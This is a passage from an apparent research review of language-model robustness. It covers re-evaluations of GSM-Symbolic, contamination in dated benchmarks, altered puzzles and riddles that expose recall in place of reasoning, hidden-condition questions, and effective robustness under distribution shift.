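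Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 randomly chosen variants, each paired with its original. When the model reasoned step by step, its accuracy was 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the variants. It got the original right and the variant wrong in 18 pairs, and the reverse in 5. If the pairs were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. But the 1,000 pairs come from only 100 templates, and at least two of the 18 failures came from the same one. The drop may be real, but it is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the number of pairs suggests.

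### The 2026 re-evaluation

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the test again on 20 of the original 25 models, all open-weight and with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Running the models themselves gave them the result for each question, so they could take the templates into account. They fitted this equation to each model's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = aₜ + b·v

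Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer, aₜ is how easy template *t* is for the model, *v* is 0 for the original problem and 1 for a variant, and *b* is the effect of changing the names and numbers. To estimate the uncertainty in *b*, the researchers drew 100 templates at random, allowing repeats, and refitted the equation. They did this 2,000 times. Because they drew whole templates instead of single questions, 50 similar failures on one problem could not count as 50 separate pieces of evidence.

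Accuracy changed significantly for only 8 of the 20 models. With 20 models, about one should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, only Phi-2's drop from 60% to 40% remained significant.

The other models may also have been affected. The instruction-trained version of Llama 3 8B lost 7.1 points and the base version lost 7.6, but only the base version's drop was significant. Scores also fell for 19 of the 20 models, which would be very unlikely if each model were equally likely to go up or down. However, the models all answered the same 100 original problems, so if those were slightly easier than the variants, nearly every model would score lower on the variants.

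The variants contain larger numbers than the original questions. The researchers compared the two sets and found a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.12, which means the shares of numbers below a given size differ by up to 12 percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged the increase unimportant. In the toy problem, the template allows only totals from 100 to 500, so it can't produce the original total of 62.

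To see how much this mattered, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a score for number size:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n

γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in the question, so each extra digit adds about 1. For the original toy problem, γ is 5.1, and for the variant with 238 toys it is 7.4. The researchers then added γ to their equation. The table shows the results for the eight models that had changed significantly. An odds ratio of 0.5 means that the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), are half as high for a variant as for the original.

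| Model | Original | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after allowing for number size | Other prompts with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | 2 of 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 (not significant) | 1 of 4 |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 (not significant) | 1 of 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0 of 4 |
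| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0 of 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0 of 4 |
| Gemma 7B (instruction-trained) | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 (not significant) | 0 of 4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 (not significant) | 0 of 4 |

Four of the eight drops were no longer significant after this adjustment. Długosz and colleagues conclude that larger numbers partly or fully explain the decline in several models. That is convincing for Phi-3.5-mini, whose odds ratio moved much closer to 1, but less so for Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, whose odds ratios hardly moved. The two Gemma drops were only just significant before the adjustment, so a small change was enough to make them non-significant.

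Ivanova and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about Phi-3.5-mini with a different method. They measured the model's error rate in plain addition and used it to predict accuracy on the three calculations in the toy problem. The predicted accuracy was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. The 4.5-point difference is nearly as large as the model's whole drop in the 2024 study, but it comes from a single template.

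Długosz and colleagues rewrote the solutions to the prompt's eight worked examples in four ways, two in ordinary language and two as short Python programs. The last column of the table shows the results. For five of the eight models, the drop from the originals to the variants was not significant under any of the four. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 72.0% on the originals and 71.2% on the variants when the examples listed the known quantities and the goal before the solution. If a model could not cope with new numbers in general, changing the layout of the examples should not have solved the problem.

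Phi-2 is the clearest case of a model that struggled with arithmetic. When it wrote a simple program and let the computer do the sums, it scored 63.0% on the original questions and 66.6% on the variants. It evidently set up the calculations well enough but made mistakes when it did them itself.

The disappearance of some drops is less informative than it looks. Under the two reworded prompts, Llama 3 8B often gave no answer, and its accuracy on the original problems fell from 55% to 21% or less. The researchers also tried the new prompts only on models that had shown a significant drop with the first one. Luck probably exaggerated some of those drops, so they would likely shrink in any second test.

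The re-evaluation therefore removes most of the support for a general claim about reasoning, but it doesn't show that small models are robust to new numbers. It also left out frontier models and the questions with irrelevant clauses.

### Irrelevant clauses

Ivanova and colleagues found that the drops in score after an irrelevant clause was added to the questions were statistically significant for all 25 models, so chance can't explain them. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but the reasoning model o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

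*GSM-Symbolic* treats subtracting the small kiwis as a failure to understand the problem, but the model could also be guessing that the questioner mentioned them because they should be left out. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this idea with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its clauses, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones in the same style. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 new clauses to be irrelevant. In one rejected clause, officials later confirmed three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the total.

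With all the clauses included, the experimenters saw almost the same drop as Apple had. With only the 117 that passed, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and no loss was distinguishable from zero. This strongly suggests that ambiguous questions caused much of the drop in the new test. They may also have caused much of the drop in Apple's test, but nobody outside Apple can check.

The filter may also have made the test too easy. A clause that reliably misleads language models could also mislead the model that judges relevance, which would then remove a clause that the test needs. The two judges often disagreed, with GPT-5.5 keeping 12% of the clauses and Claude Opus 36%, and no people checked their decisions. Some of Apple's examples are also hard to call ambiguous. One problem gave the current prices of some school supplies, asked how much Liam should pay now, and mentioned that prices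 had been 10% lower last year. The reasoning model o1-preview wrongly took 10% off the current prices.

### Tests with dated questions

Researchers who know when each question first appeared can also look for leaks without writing imitations of an old test. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects programming problems from competition websites along with their release dates. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model did much worse on problems published after August 2023, and GPT-4o did worse from November 2023, around its reported training cutoff. If the problems had become harder, both models' scores should have dropped at the same time. The drops also occurred mainly on problems from one website, LeetCode, while scores on problems from another, AtCoder, stayed fairly stable, as would happen if the models had memorized LeetCode solutions.

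The absence of a drop is harder to interpret. In *Test of Time* (2025), o4-mini reworded 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing which programs would solve them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on problems from after their training cutoffs, but they showed no clear decline with the reworded text. Rewording the problems did not change whether the older solutions were in the training data. Perhaps the models could recall them only when they saw the original wording.

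A drop in scores after the cutoff doesn't prove contamination either. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes all came after the models' cutoffs, and four of the five did better on the earlier questions. The models could not have memorized the answers, but they may have known more about the months closest to their training data.

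One solution is to compare the model with one that has no reason to change at the same date. Suppose a model solves 50% of the problems published before its cutoff and 35% of those published after, a drop of 15 points. A model whose training data ended before any of the problems appeared scores 40% and 32% on the same two groups. Its drop of 8 points can't come from leaks, so it probably reflects harder problems. The estimated effect of leaks on the first model is 15 − 8 = 7 points. This works only if harder problems affect both models equally, and a much weaker model would be a poor comparison. Another solution is to look for a sudden change in scores at the cutoff, since knowledge and difficulty should change gradually. With methods like these, Zhang and Stadie found a sign of leakage at the cutoff in one case, but no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious in a simple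 before-and-after comparison.

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on math competitions as soon as the problems come out. It found strong signs that the 2024 AIME had leaked, since many models scored 10% to 20% higher on it than expected from their results on the 2025 AIME. Yet the best models also did very well on new problems. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% across four competitions from 2025, including 95.0% on the AIME, where the top 1% of human participants scored 84.4%. GPT-5 came out after those competitions, so a leak is possible, but the organizers choose problems that are meant to be original, and no earlier copies should have existed.

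These competitions have few questions, and here too the statistics can make scores look more precise than they are. Balunovic and colleagues ask each model every question four times and treat the answers as independent. For a model with 90% accuracy on 30 questions, this gives a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 120), or 2.7 points. If the model's four attempts at each question were always all right or all wrong, there would be only 30 independent results, and the correct standard error would be 5.5 points. A gap of a few points between two leading models, or between two years of the same competition, could easily be due to chance.

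Dated tests also stop being fresh as new models are trained on more recent data. *USA* (2026) describes the sixth release of LiveCodeBench as having 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. All of them came out before Claude Fable 5.1's June 2026 cutoff, so none are fresh for that model.

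## Do models solve the familiar version of a problem instead of the one asked?

Many models released up to early 2026 often solve the familiar version of a problem instead of the one asked, though how often varies widely by model. In one test with altered riddles, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86% correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 35%. When a variant changes names and numbers, as in *GSM-Symbolic*, a model can still use the method it remembers. The variants in this section mostly change a rule or condition so that the remembered solution is wrong, as when the wolf in the river-crossing puzzle eats the cabbage.

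### Addition in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested models on 11 tasks, each under its usual conditions and under "counterfactual" conditions that the prompt spelled out. For example, Python numbers list items from 0, so they invented a version that starts from 1. In chess, they swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops, then asked whether an opening was legal. If both versions of a task are equally hard, a model that has learned the general procedure should do about equally well on them.

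Addition in base 9 shows how this works. The digits run from 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. In 25 + 36, the last digits add up to eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so we write 2 and carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 62. Children learn the same procedure at school, except that they carry at ten instead of nine, so a model that answers 61 has added in base 10.

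The model might also have failed to understand what "base 9" means. To check this, Wu and colleagues described the rule in the same way but asked a much easier question, such as which number comes after 18 (in base 9, it is 20). A model that passes this check but fails at addition understands the instruction but can't do the sum.

The four models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and a version of Google's PaLM 2. They usually scored above chance on the counterfactual tasks but well below their scores on the ordinary ones, and in arithmetic some models' scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks. Giving it up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in arithmetic but didn't close it.

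Familiarity seems to have mattered more than closeness to the usual rule. All four models added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are nearer to 10. GPT-4 also did best on retuned guitars when the tuning was a popular alternative.

Some of the gap may arise because the unfamiliar versions are harder. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than in base 10, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they expected people to manage the unfamiliar versions given enough time.

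Models that did better on the ordinary version of a task usually did better on the changed one too. There would be little reason to expect this if the models were only reciting. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models both reason and recite, which fits their results better than either explanation alone.

### Classic puzzles with a changed condition

The prompts in those tests explicitly stated the new rule. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues changed puzzles without telling the models. They wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles and tested 11 models, including commercial ones released between October 2024 and May 2025.

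In one of the original puzzles, an ant sits on each corner of a triangle. Each ant picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. What is the probability that two of them collide? The ants avoid each other only if all three go the same way around, which happens in two of the eight equally likely combinations, so the answer is 1 − 2/8 = 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't meet head-on and the probability is 0. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4 to the altered version, giving a derivation that is correct for the original.

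The models were close to perfect on the original puzzles. Their scores on the altered ones were much lower:

| Model | Altered puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| o3 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3% |
| Phi-4 | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o | 29.5% |
| InternLM | 26.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1% |

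Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that told the model to read the problem twice, list the given information, avoid memorized solutions and check its answer. This raised the scores of the five open-weight models by 5 to 10 points and those of the commercial models by about 10, but most of the gap remained.

They conclude that people do better than the models. However, the people in their study only graded answers and didn't attempt the puzzles, so no data support the comparison. Some of the official answers are also debatable. In one well-known puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of gunmen and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. He should choose the lions, because they would have starved to death. In the altered version, the lions have gone three days without food and the fires burn in fireplaces. The official answer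 is the room with the fireplaces, though the clumsy wording doesn't make that obvious. But the commercial models chose the lions and explained that after three days they would be dead or too weak to hurt anyone. That is false, and the mistake most likely came from the original riddle.

### People and models on the same riddles

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) did test people. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the straightforward answer became the right one. In one original riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left over.

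Nine models answered each riddle ten times, and 100 adults answered six riddles each. The last column of the table comes from a separate memory test. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and counted how often it supplied the rest almost word for word.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Genuine riddles recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
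| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

The altered riddles were easier than the genuine ones for people but harder for every model. Of the models' errors on the altered riddles, 91% involved looking for a trick that wasn't there.

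The human scores are good evidence that the altered riddles have a plain reading that most people find, but much weaker evidence that people don't make the same mistake of giving the original riddle's answer. People can only make that mistake if they remember the original answer, and these participants mostly didn't know the riddles. They solved only half of the genuine ones, and the researchers excluded the eight responses where someone had seen the riddle before. A fairer comparison would use people who have memorized the originals.

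The conditions also differed. The people had no time limit, while the prompt asked the models for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used an extended reasoning mode, so the results show what these models do when they answer quickly.

### Recall, or a sensible guess about the question?

Many researchers interpret such failures as recall instead of reasoning. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) compares them to what psychologists call weak inhibitory control, which is difficulty suppressing a habitual response when the situation calls for another. The survey lists pretraining as one of the causes, since it rewards a model for completing common patterns.

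The opposing view is that a question closely resembling a famous puzzle is ambiguous, because the person may have mistyped the puzzle. Suppose that for every person who deliberately asks the altered question, 1,000 mean to ask the ordinary one, and 2 of those 1,000 type the altered wording by accident. A model that gives the ordinary answer to the altered wording would then be right for two of the three people who sent it, although a better reply would mention both readings.

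Models do sometimes seem to treat odd wording as a mistake and correct it. In one answer to the ant puzzle, the model explicitly interpreted "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as picking a direction at random. The lion puzzle is different, because a model correcting a suspected typo could have pointed it out and would have had no reason to claim that lions starve in three days.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested the typo explanation directly. They used 158 pairs of short problems in Chinese, most at primary-school level. In one original problem, two cars set off towards each other from cities 300 km apart, at 60 and 70 km/h, and meet after 300/130, or about 2.3, hours. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other and never meet. The researchers then repeated the test, but told the model that the problems were guaranteed to be correct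 and that it should follow their literal meaning.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |

If models had mainly been correcting typos, the instruction should have removed most of the gap. It removed about a fifth for o1 and about a seventeenth for DeepSeek-R1. One flaw is that 32 of the altered problems have no solution, and a guarantee that the problems are correct might suggest that they do. Yet o1's score on those problems also rose, from 14% to 27%. With the instruction, Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy on the original problems fell from 82% to 44%, and Yan and colleagues found models reading too literally and quibbling over ordinary words, such as what it means for a game to be "fair".

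Another defence of the models is that brain-teasers catch people off guard too. Yan and colleagues therefore showed the models five other altered problems with their solutions before asking the question. With these examples, o1 scored 44% and DeepSeek-R1 28%. A person who had just seen five trick questions would presumably expect a sixth, although nobody tested this.

Ambiguity can't explain the base-9 results, because those prompts stated the rule and the models could apply it to easier questions. It probably explains some of the failures on altered puzzles, especially where the new wording is awkward. Fascendini and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter whether the models' behaviour is called pattern matching or rational inference, since either way the models don't check whether a riddle needs a trick. Their argument is convincing when the proposed trick contradicts the text, but less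 so when a model detects an oddity in the text and wrongly infers what the user meant.

### A new story with the same answer

Recalling an old solution should do little harm if the old answer is still correct. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite school maths problems, changing the story but keeping the numbers, calculations and answer. For example, a problem about the spread of an infection became one about the spread of a rumour. They did the same to two existing sets of variants, GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus. GSM-Plus includes changed calculations and distracting sentences.

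The table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy fell below its score on the original GSM8K problems. The average covers all 14 configurations tested.

| Model | New story only | New names and numbers, then a new story | GSM-Plus changes, then a new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 4.5 | 11.8 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 2.6 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| o3 | 3.4 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
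| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Average | 4.0 | 8.3 | 13.5 |

GPT-5.1 was among the newest models tested, and its scores in the last two columns fell more than those of any model from another generation or company. Paraphrasing the problems alone lowered the models' scores by 1.2 points on average.

These drops probably overstate the effect of a new story. Singh and colleagues used three other models to filter the rewrites and removed many that were easy for all three, so the rest are harder than a random selection. Some rewrites also add a step. In one version, a shopper with $1,100 spends all but $11. In another, she has 1% of her money left, so finding the same $11 takes an extra calculation.

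The errors also don't look much like recited answers, since a recited answer would have been right. Singh and colleagues describe models confusing units, losing track of conditions and, in some cases, using a solution method that belonged to a slightly different problem. In one model-written story, someone had already used some spoons while cooking, but models counted them as available for setting the table. The clearest sign of memorization came from a few faulty rewrites that had accidentally changed the numbers. Models sometimes still gave the answer to the original problem, so they scored high where they should have scored low.

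### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger models memorize more text, so they might rely on it more, even when a problem has changed. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McKenzie and colleagues, which found that larger models can do worse on tasks that contradict common text. This could mean that larger models lose more points than smaller ones when a familiar problem changes, or that they score lower on the changed problem. Only a lower score on the changed problem would be a reason to prefer a small model.

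The results from Yan and colleagues support the first claim but not the second. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 fell from 35% on the original problems to 13% on the altered ones, and the 14-billion-parameter version fell from 66% to 19%. The larger model lost more than twice as many points but still solved more of the altered problems. Across all the models, scores on the original and altered problems correlated at 0.72. Wu and colleagues found much the same in 2023, except on questions about compass directions, where GPT-4 did best with the usual directions but lost the most when they changed, while PaLM 2 lost the least. Neither developer had published its model's size, and the models were trained on different data.

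On the riddles, the second claim holds for at least one pair of models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 35% of the altered riddles, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 57%. Opus could also recite four times as many of the originals. Fascendini and colleagues found the same pattern across individual riddles: the better a model remembered a riddle, the better it did on the original and the worse it did on the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of solving the altered riddle by 0.76, which lowers a 50% chance to about 43%.

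Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception to this pattern, since it could recite as many riddles as Opus and still solved 86% of the altered ones. Based on the figures in the table, the rank correlation between recall and accuracy on altered riddles is −0.88 for the other eight models but only −0.38 with Gemini included. Remembering the original is therefore a handicap for most of these models, but a model can overcome it. The study doesn't explain how Gemini did so. Size alone predicts accuracy poorly, since Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5, with 397 billion, both solved about half.

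It is also unclear how much reasoning helps. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o missed and missed only 3 that GPT-4o solved, but reasoning is only one of the differences between the two models. Yan and colleagues found no benefit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on altered problems, where it got 25% right when it reasoned at length and 27% when it didn't. In *GSM-SEM*, going from minimal to medium reasoning reduced GPT-5's largest drop from 12.9 to 9.1 points and left GPT-5.1's almost unchanged. Nobody has run the altered riddles on the same 2026 model with and without extended reasoning, which would be the most useful comparison.

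### Hidden conditions in everyday questions

The newest models in these tests are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none of the tests includes GPT-6 or a Claude Fable model. The most recent results come from everyday questions rather than famous puzzles, so they are only indirect evidence about memorization.

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: the car wash is 50 metres away, so should I walk or drive? Most chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that "drive" is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model that always recommends driving would also get it right. One should also ask about walking to the car wash to buy a gift card, when the car can stay at home. Their measure of selectivity is

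S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often a model acts on the hidden condition when it applies, and p_R is how often it still does so after a small edit removes the condition. A model that gives the same answer to both versions scores 0.

Across 100 pairs of questions, Claude Opus 4.6 acted on the condition every time it applied, but also 18% of the time when it didn't. Its selectivity, the difference between these two rates, was therefore 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 (92% and 31%), Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.83 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.88. The human raters scored 0.87, but this figure is inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed. All ten models tested acted on a condition that didn't apply more often than they overlooked one that did, the same pattern as with the altered riddles.

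Models still make the original mistake, however. On a broader set of questions, GPT-5.4 was right only 61% of the time when something, like the car, had to be physically present. Model size made no consistent difference on the car-wash question. All four Qwen3 models tested, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, got it wrong.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested newer models on 1,145 impossible requests, such as moving water with a slotted spoon. The requests included unnecessary numbers that could lead a model to calculate an answer. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the problem and declined to give a plan 55% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 46% of the time. Their predecessors, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did so 45% and 41% of the time. The researchers selected requests that had already made a strong model fail, so ordinary users would see far fewer such errors. Because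 every request was impossible, a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. In many cases where a model had gone along with a request, it could state the relevant fact when asked about it separately.

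## Are these the shifts that the 2021 warning was about?

Of the three forms, only outdated knowledge closely matches the robustness section of the 2021 agenda. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that models would have to adapt to an evolving world, and a model that gives last year's prime minister as the current one has failed to adapt. Altered tasks match less closely, because a model that solves the familiar puzzle instead of the one in the prompt competently carries out the wrong routine, much like the assistant that books a flight to the wrong city.

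Prompt wording fits the agenda's robustness section worst, but it fits the passage on honesty. There, Hendrycks and colleagues noted that language models gave a different explanation each time someone asked for one, and sometimes gave worse answers when they knew better ones. They recommended testing models for inconsistency, because a model that contradicts itself can't be asserting only what it believes. The point about worse answers also applies to a model that knows Vietnam's new provinces but still gives the old ones.

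### Four tests

The importance of a failure depends on whether it arises naturally, how large it is, whether it harms anyone in use, and whether researchers can distinguish it from the task simply being hard, as well as on whether it resembles a passage in the 2021 warning.

| | Natural? | Large? | Harmful in use? | Separable from difficulty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt layout and wording | Wording yes, odd layouts rarely | Small on average for strong models | Yes, if software has to read the reply | Mostly |
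| Facts and events after the cutoff | Yes | Yes, for recent events | Probably | Yes, if the date of the change is known |
| Altered tasks | Seldom shown | Very, for some models | Little evidence | Sometimes |

People reword requests all the time, but the largest format effects came from deliberate searches for the best and worst layouts. Strong models lose little on average (2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 in *Brittlebench*, for example), although individual answers can still flip.

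Changes in wording are easier to separate from changes in difficulty than the other two forms of shift are, because the correct answer stays the same. *The Wording Effect* (2026) argues that if the answer is fixed across rephrasings, only the wording can explain a change in correctness. That is nearly right, but a careful experiment also needs repeated runs, and human readers to check whether the new wording is harder to follow.

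Facts go out of date on their own, so researchers don't have to construct this shift. They can also isolate its effect, either by comparing the model with a control trained on newer text or by testing it on a change whose date they know.

Researchers wrote nearly all the altered tasks themselves, and no one knows how often ordinary users send anything similar. Performance can drop hugely, as it did on the altered riddles. Greater difficulty can't explain those failures, since people found the altered versions easier, but it may explain part of the drop on maths problems with larger numbers.

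Harm is the hardest of the four to judge, because researchers have counted wrong answers far more often than they have tracked the consequences. It is reasonable to infer from test results that a stray code fence could stop an ordering system, or that a lawyer could lose a case by applying this year's law to events in 2017, but neither is a recorded accident.

### Mild changes and repeated steps

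A changed separator in a prompt is the kind of mild shift that Hendrycks and colleagues advised researchers to spend less time on. They wanted models to endure "once-in-a-century events", and a missing colon is neither rare nor hard for people to handle.

But the agenda also said that systems must be "unusually" robust, and its stop-sign example depended on the large number of rare cases. Prompts pose a similar problem, because users can phrase a request in more ways than any developer can test.

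Small failure rates also add up when a system acts many times. Suppose an AI agent carries out a task in 100 steps, and each step has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that every step succeeds is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. To bring that down to 1%, the failure rate at each step would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

The 63% figure depends heavily on the assumption that steps fail independently, but an agent often works under the same instructions throughout a task. If 1% of layouts made every step fail and the rest caused no failures, the average failure rate per step would still be 1%, but 99% of tasks would run without failure. Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes, so a failed step needn't mean a failed task. The figure is therefore a poor forecast for any real agent, but it shows why someone who runs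 long tasks might worry about an error rate that looks negligible on a benchmark.

### The missing familiar test set

Effective robustness was meant to answer questions like these by comparing a model's score on shifted data with the score expected from its results on familiar data. For a language model, it is unclear which data should count as familiar, and the choice can reverse the result.

Suppose one model learned mostly from news and another mostly from online forums. Each scores 85% on the kind of text it learned from and 75% on the other kind, and both score 70% on medical text. Suppose also that models scoring 85% on the familiar test usually score 70% on medical text, and models scoring 75% usually score 60%. If news is the familiar test, the forum model has 10 points of effective robustness and the news model has none. If forum posts are the familiar test, the news model has the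 10 points and the forum model has none.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found this reversal in image models. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when the familiar test came from ImageNet, and the ImageNet models generally looked more robust when it came from YFCC.

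Their solution is to predict the shifted score from both familiar scores. Let s(a) = log(a/(1 − a)), the same stretched scale that the earlier image researchers used. Then:

s(expected accuracy) = w₁ · s(a₁) + w₂ · s(a₂) + b

Here a₁ and a₂ are a model's accuracies on the two familiar tests, and the other letters are constants fitted to many models. ImageNet models appeared to have 3.9 points of effective robustness on one set of new photographs when the only familiar test came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. The figure fell to 0.6 when the formula included both familiar tests.

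The same problem may affect the reading-comprehension results of Awadalla and colleagues, in which models without extra training on SQuAD looked unusually robust. On SQuAD, the best model with that training scored more than 10 points higher than the best model given only a few examples in its prompt, but the two did about equally well on the shifted data. The prompted model therefore looked more robust only because it scored lower on SQuAD.

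Applying the solution to a commercial language model would take a familiar test for each major ingredient of its training data, and developers publish only broad categories. Even researchers who train their own models have trouble. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, write that they lacked paired familiar and shifted datasets, so they compared models' losses on general text with their losses on standard tests. Using more than 6,000 saved versions of models, they found that the two losses followed a curve of this form:

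L_test ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

The E terms are the lowest losses a model could reach with that training data, and K and κ set the curve's shape. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, but changing the model's size hardly moved it, so a larger model mostly got further along the same curve. In the terms of the image studies, size improved performance on the tests without adding effective robustness. Awadalla and colleagues had similarly found no strong relationship between size and effective robustness in two older model families.

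These results also suggest that models from different companies have no single baseline, since each company uses different data. Researchers who define "unfamiliar" themselves can end up with a mixed collection of inputs. Besides typos, the out-of-distribution inputs in *At the Edge of Understanding* include unusual language styles and prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, which have little in common except that they were expected to be rare.

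### Changed datasets and larger models

On older kinds of text shift, larger models sometimes did much better. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested four of OpenAI's InstructGPT models on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Each prompt showed 16 examples of each kind, labelled "foo" and "bar" instead of "positive" and "negative", so a model had to work out from the examples what the labels meant. The examples and the test questions came either from the same collection of reviews, SST-2, or from two different ones. OpenAI had not published the models' sizes, so the table's ordering by size is an assumption.

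| Source of examples and questions | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from SST-2 | 80% | 91% | 94% | 93% |
| Examples from SST-2, questions from Rotten Tomatoes | 54% | 63% | 90% | 93% |
| Examples from Rotten Tomatoes, questions from SST-2 | 44% | 61% | 90% | 92% |

The smallest model lost up to 36 points and ended below the 50% expected from guessing, while the largest lost at most 1 point. Each score comes from only 100 questions, so the third model's 4-point loss could be chance, but the losses of the two smallest models could not.

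The most informative comparison is between the second and third models, which were only 3 points apart when the examples and questions matched, but 27 to 29 points apart when they didn't. Robustness seems to have improved more than the matched scores would predict, unlike in the results on general text. The gain may be specific to this task, in which models had to apply an invented rule from one collection to another. The shift was also mild, since both collections are film reviews. The experiment is good evidence that scale can remove an old weakness, but not that it does so for every shift.

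### Prompts from new users

The closest study of natural shifts in prompts used messages that people had really sent. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, call their method LENS. They started from WildChat, a collection of conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 with people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their data. They kept the first message and reply from 479,000 English conversations and divided them in three ways:

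- by time, into 12 equal periods
- by user group, according to when people first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day
- by place, using nine cities, states and regions, including California, Moscow and Tokyo

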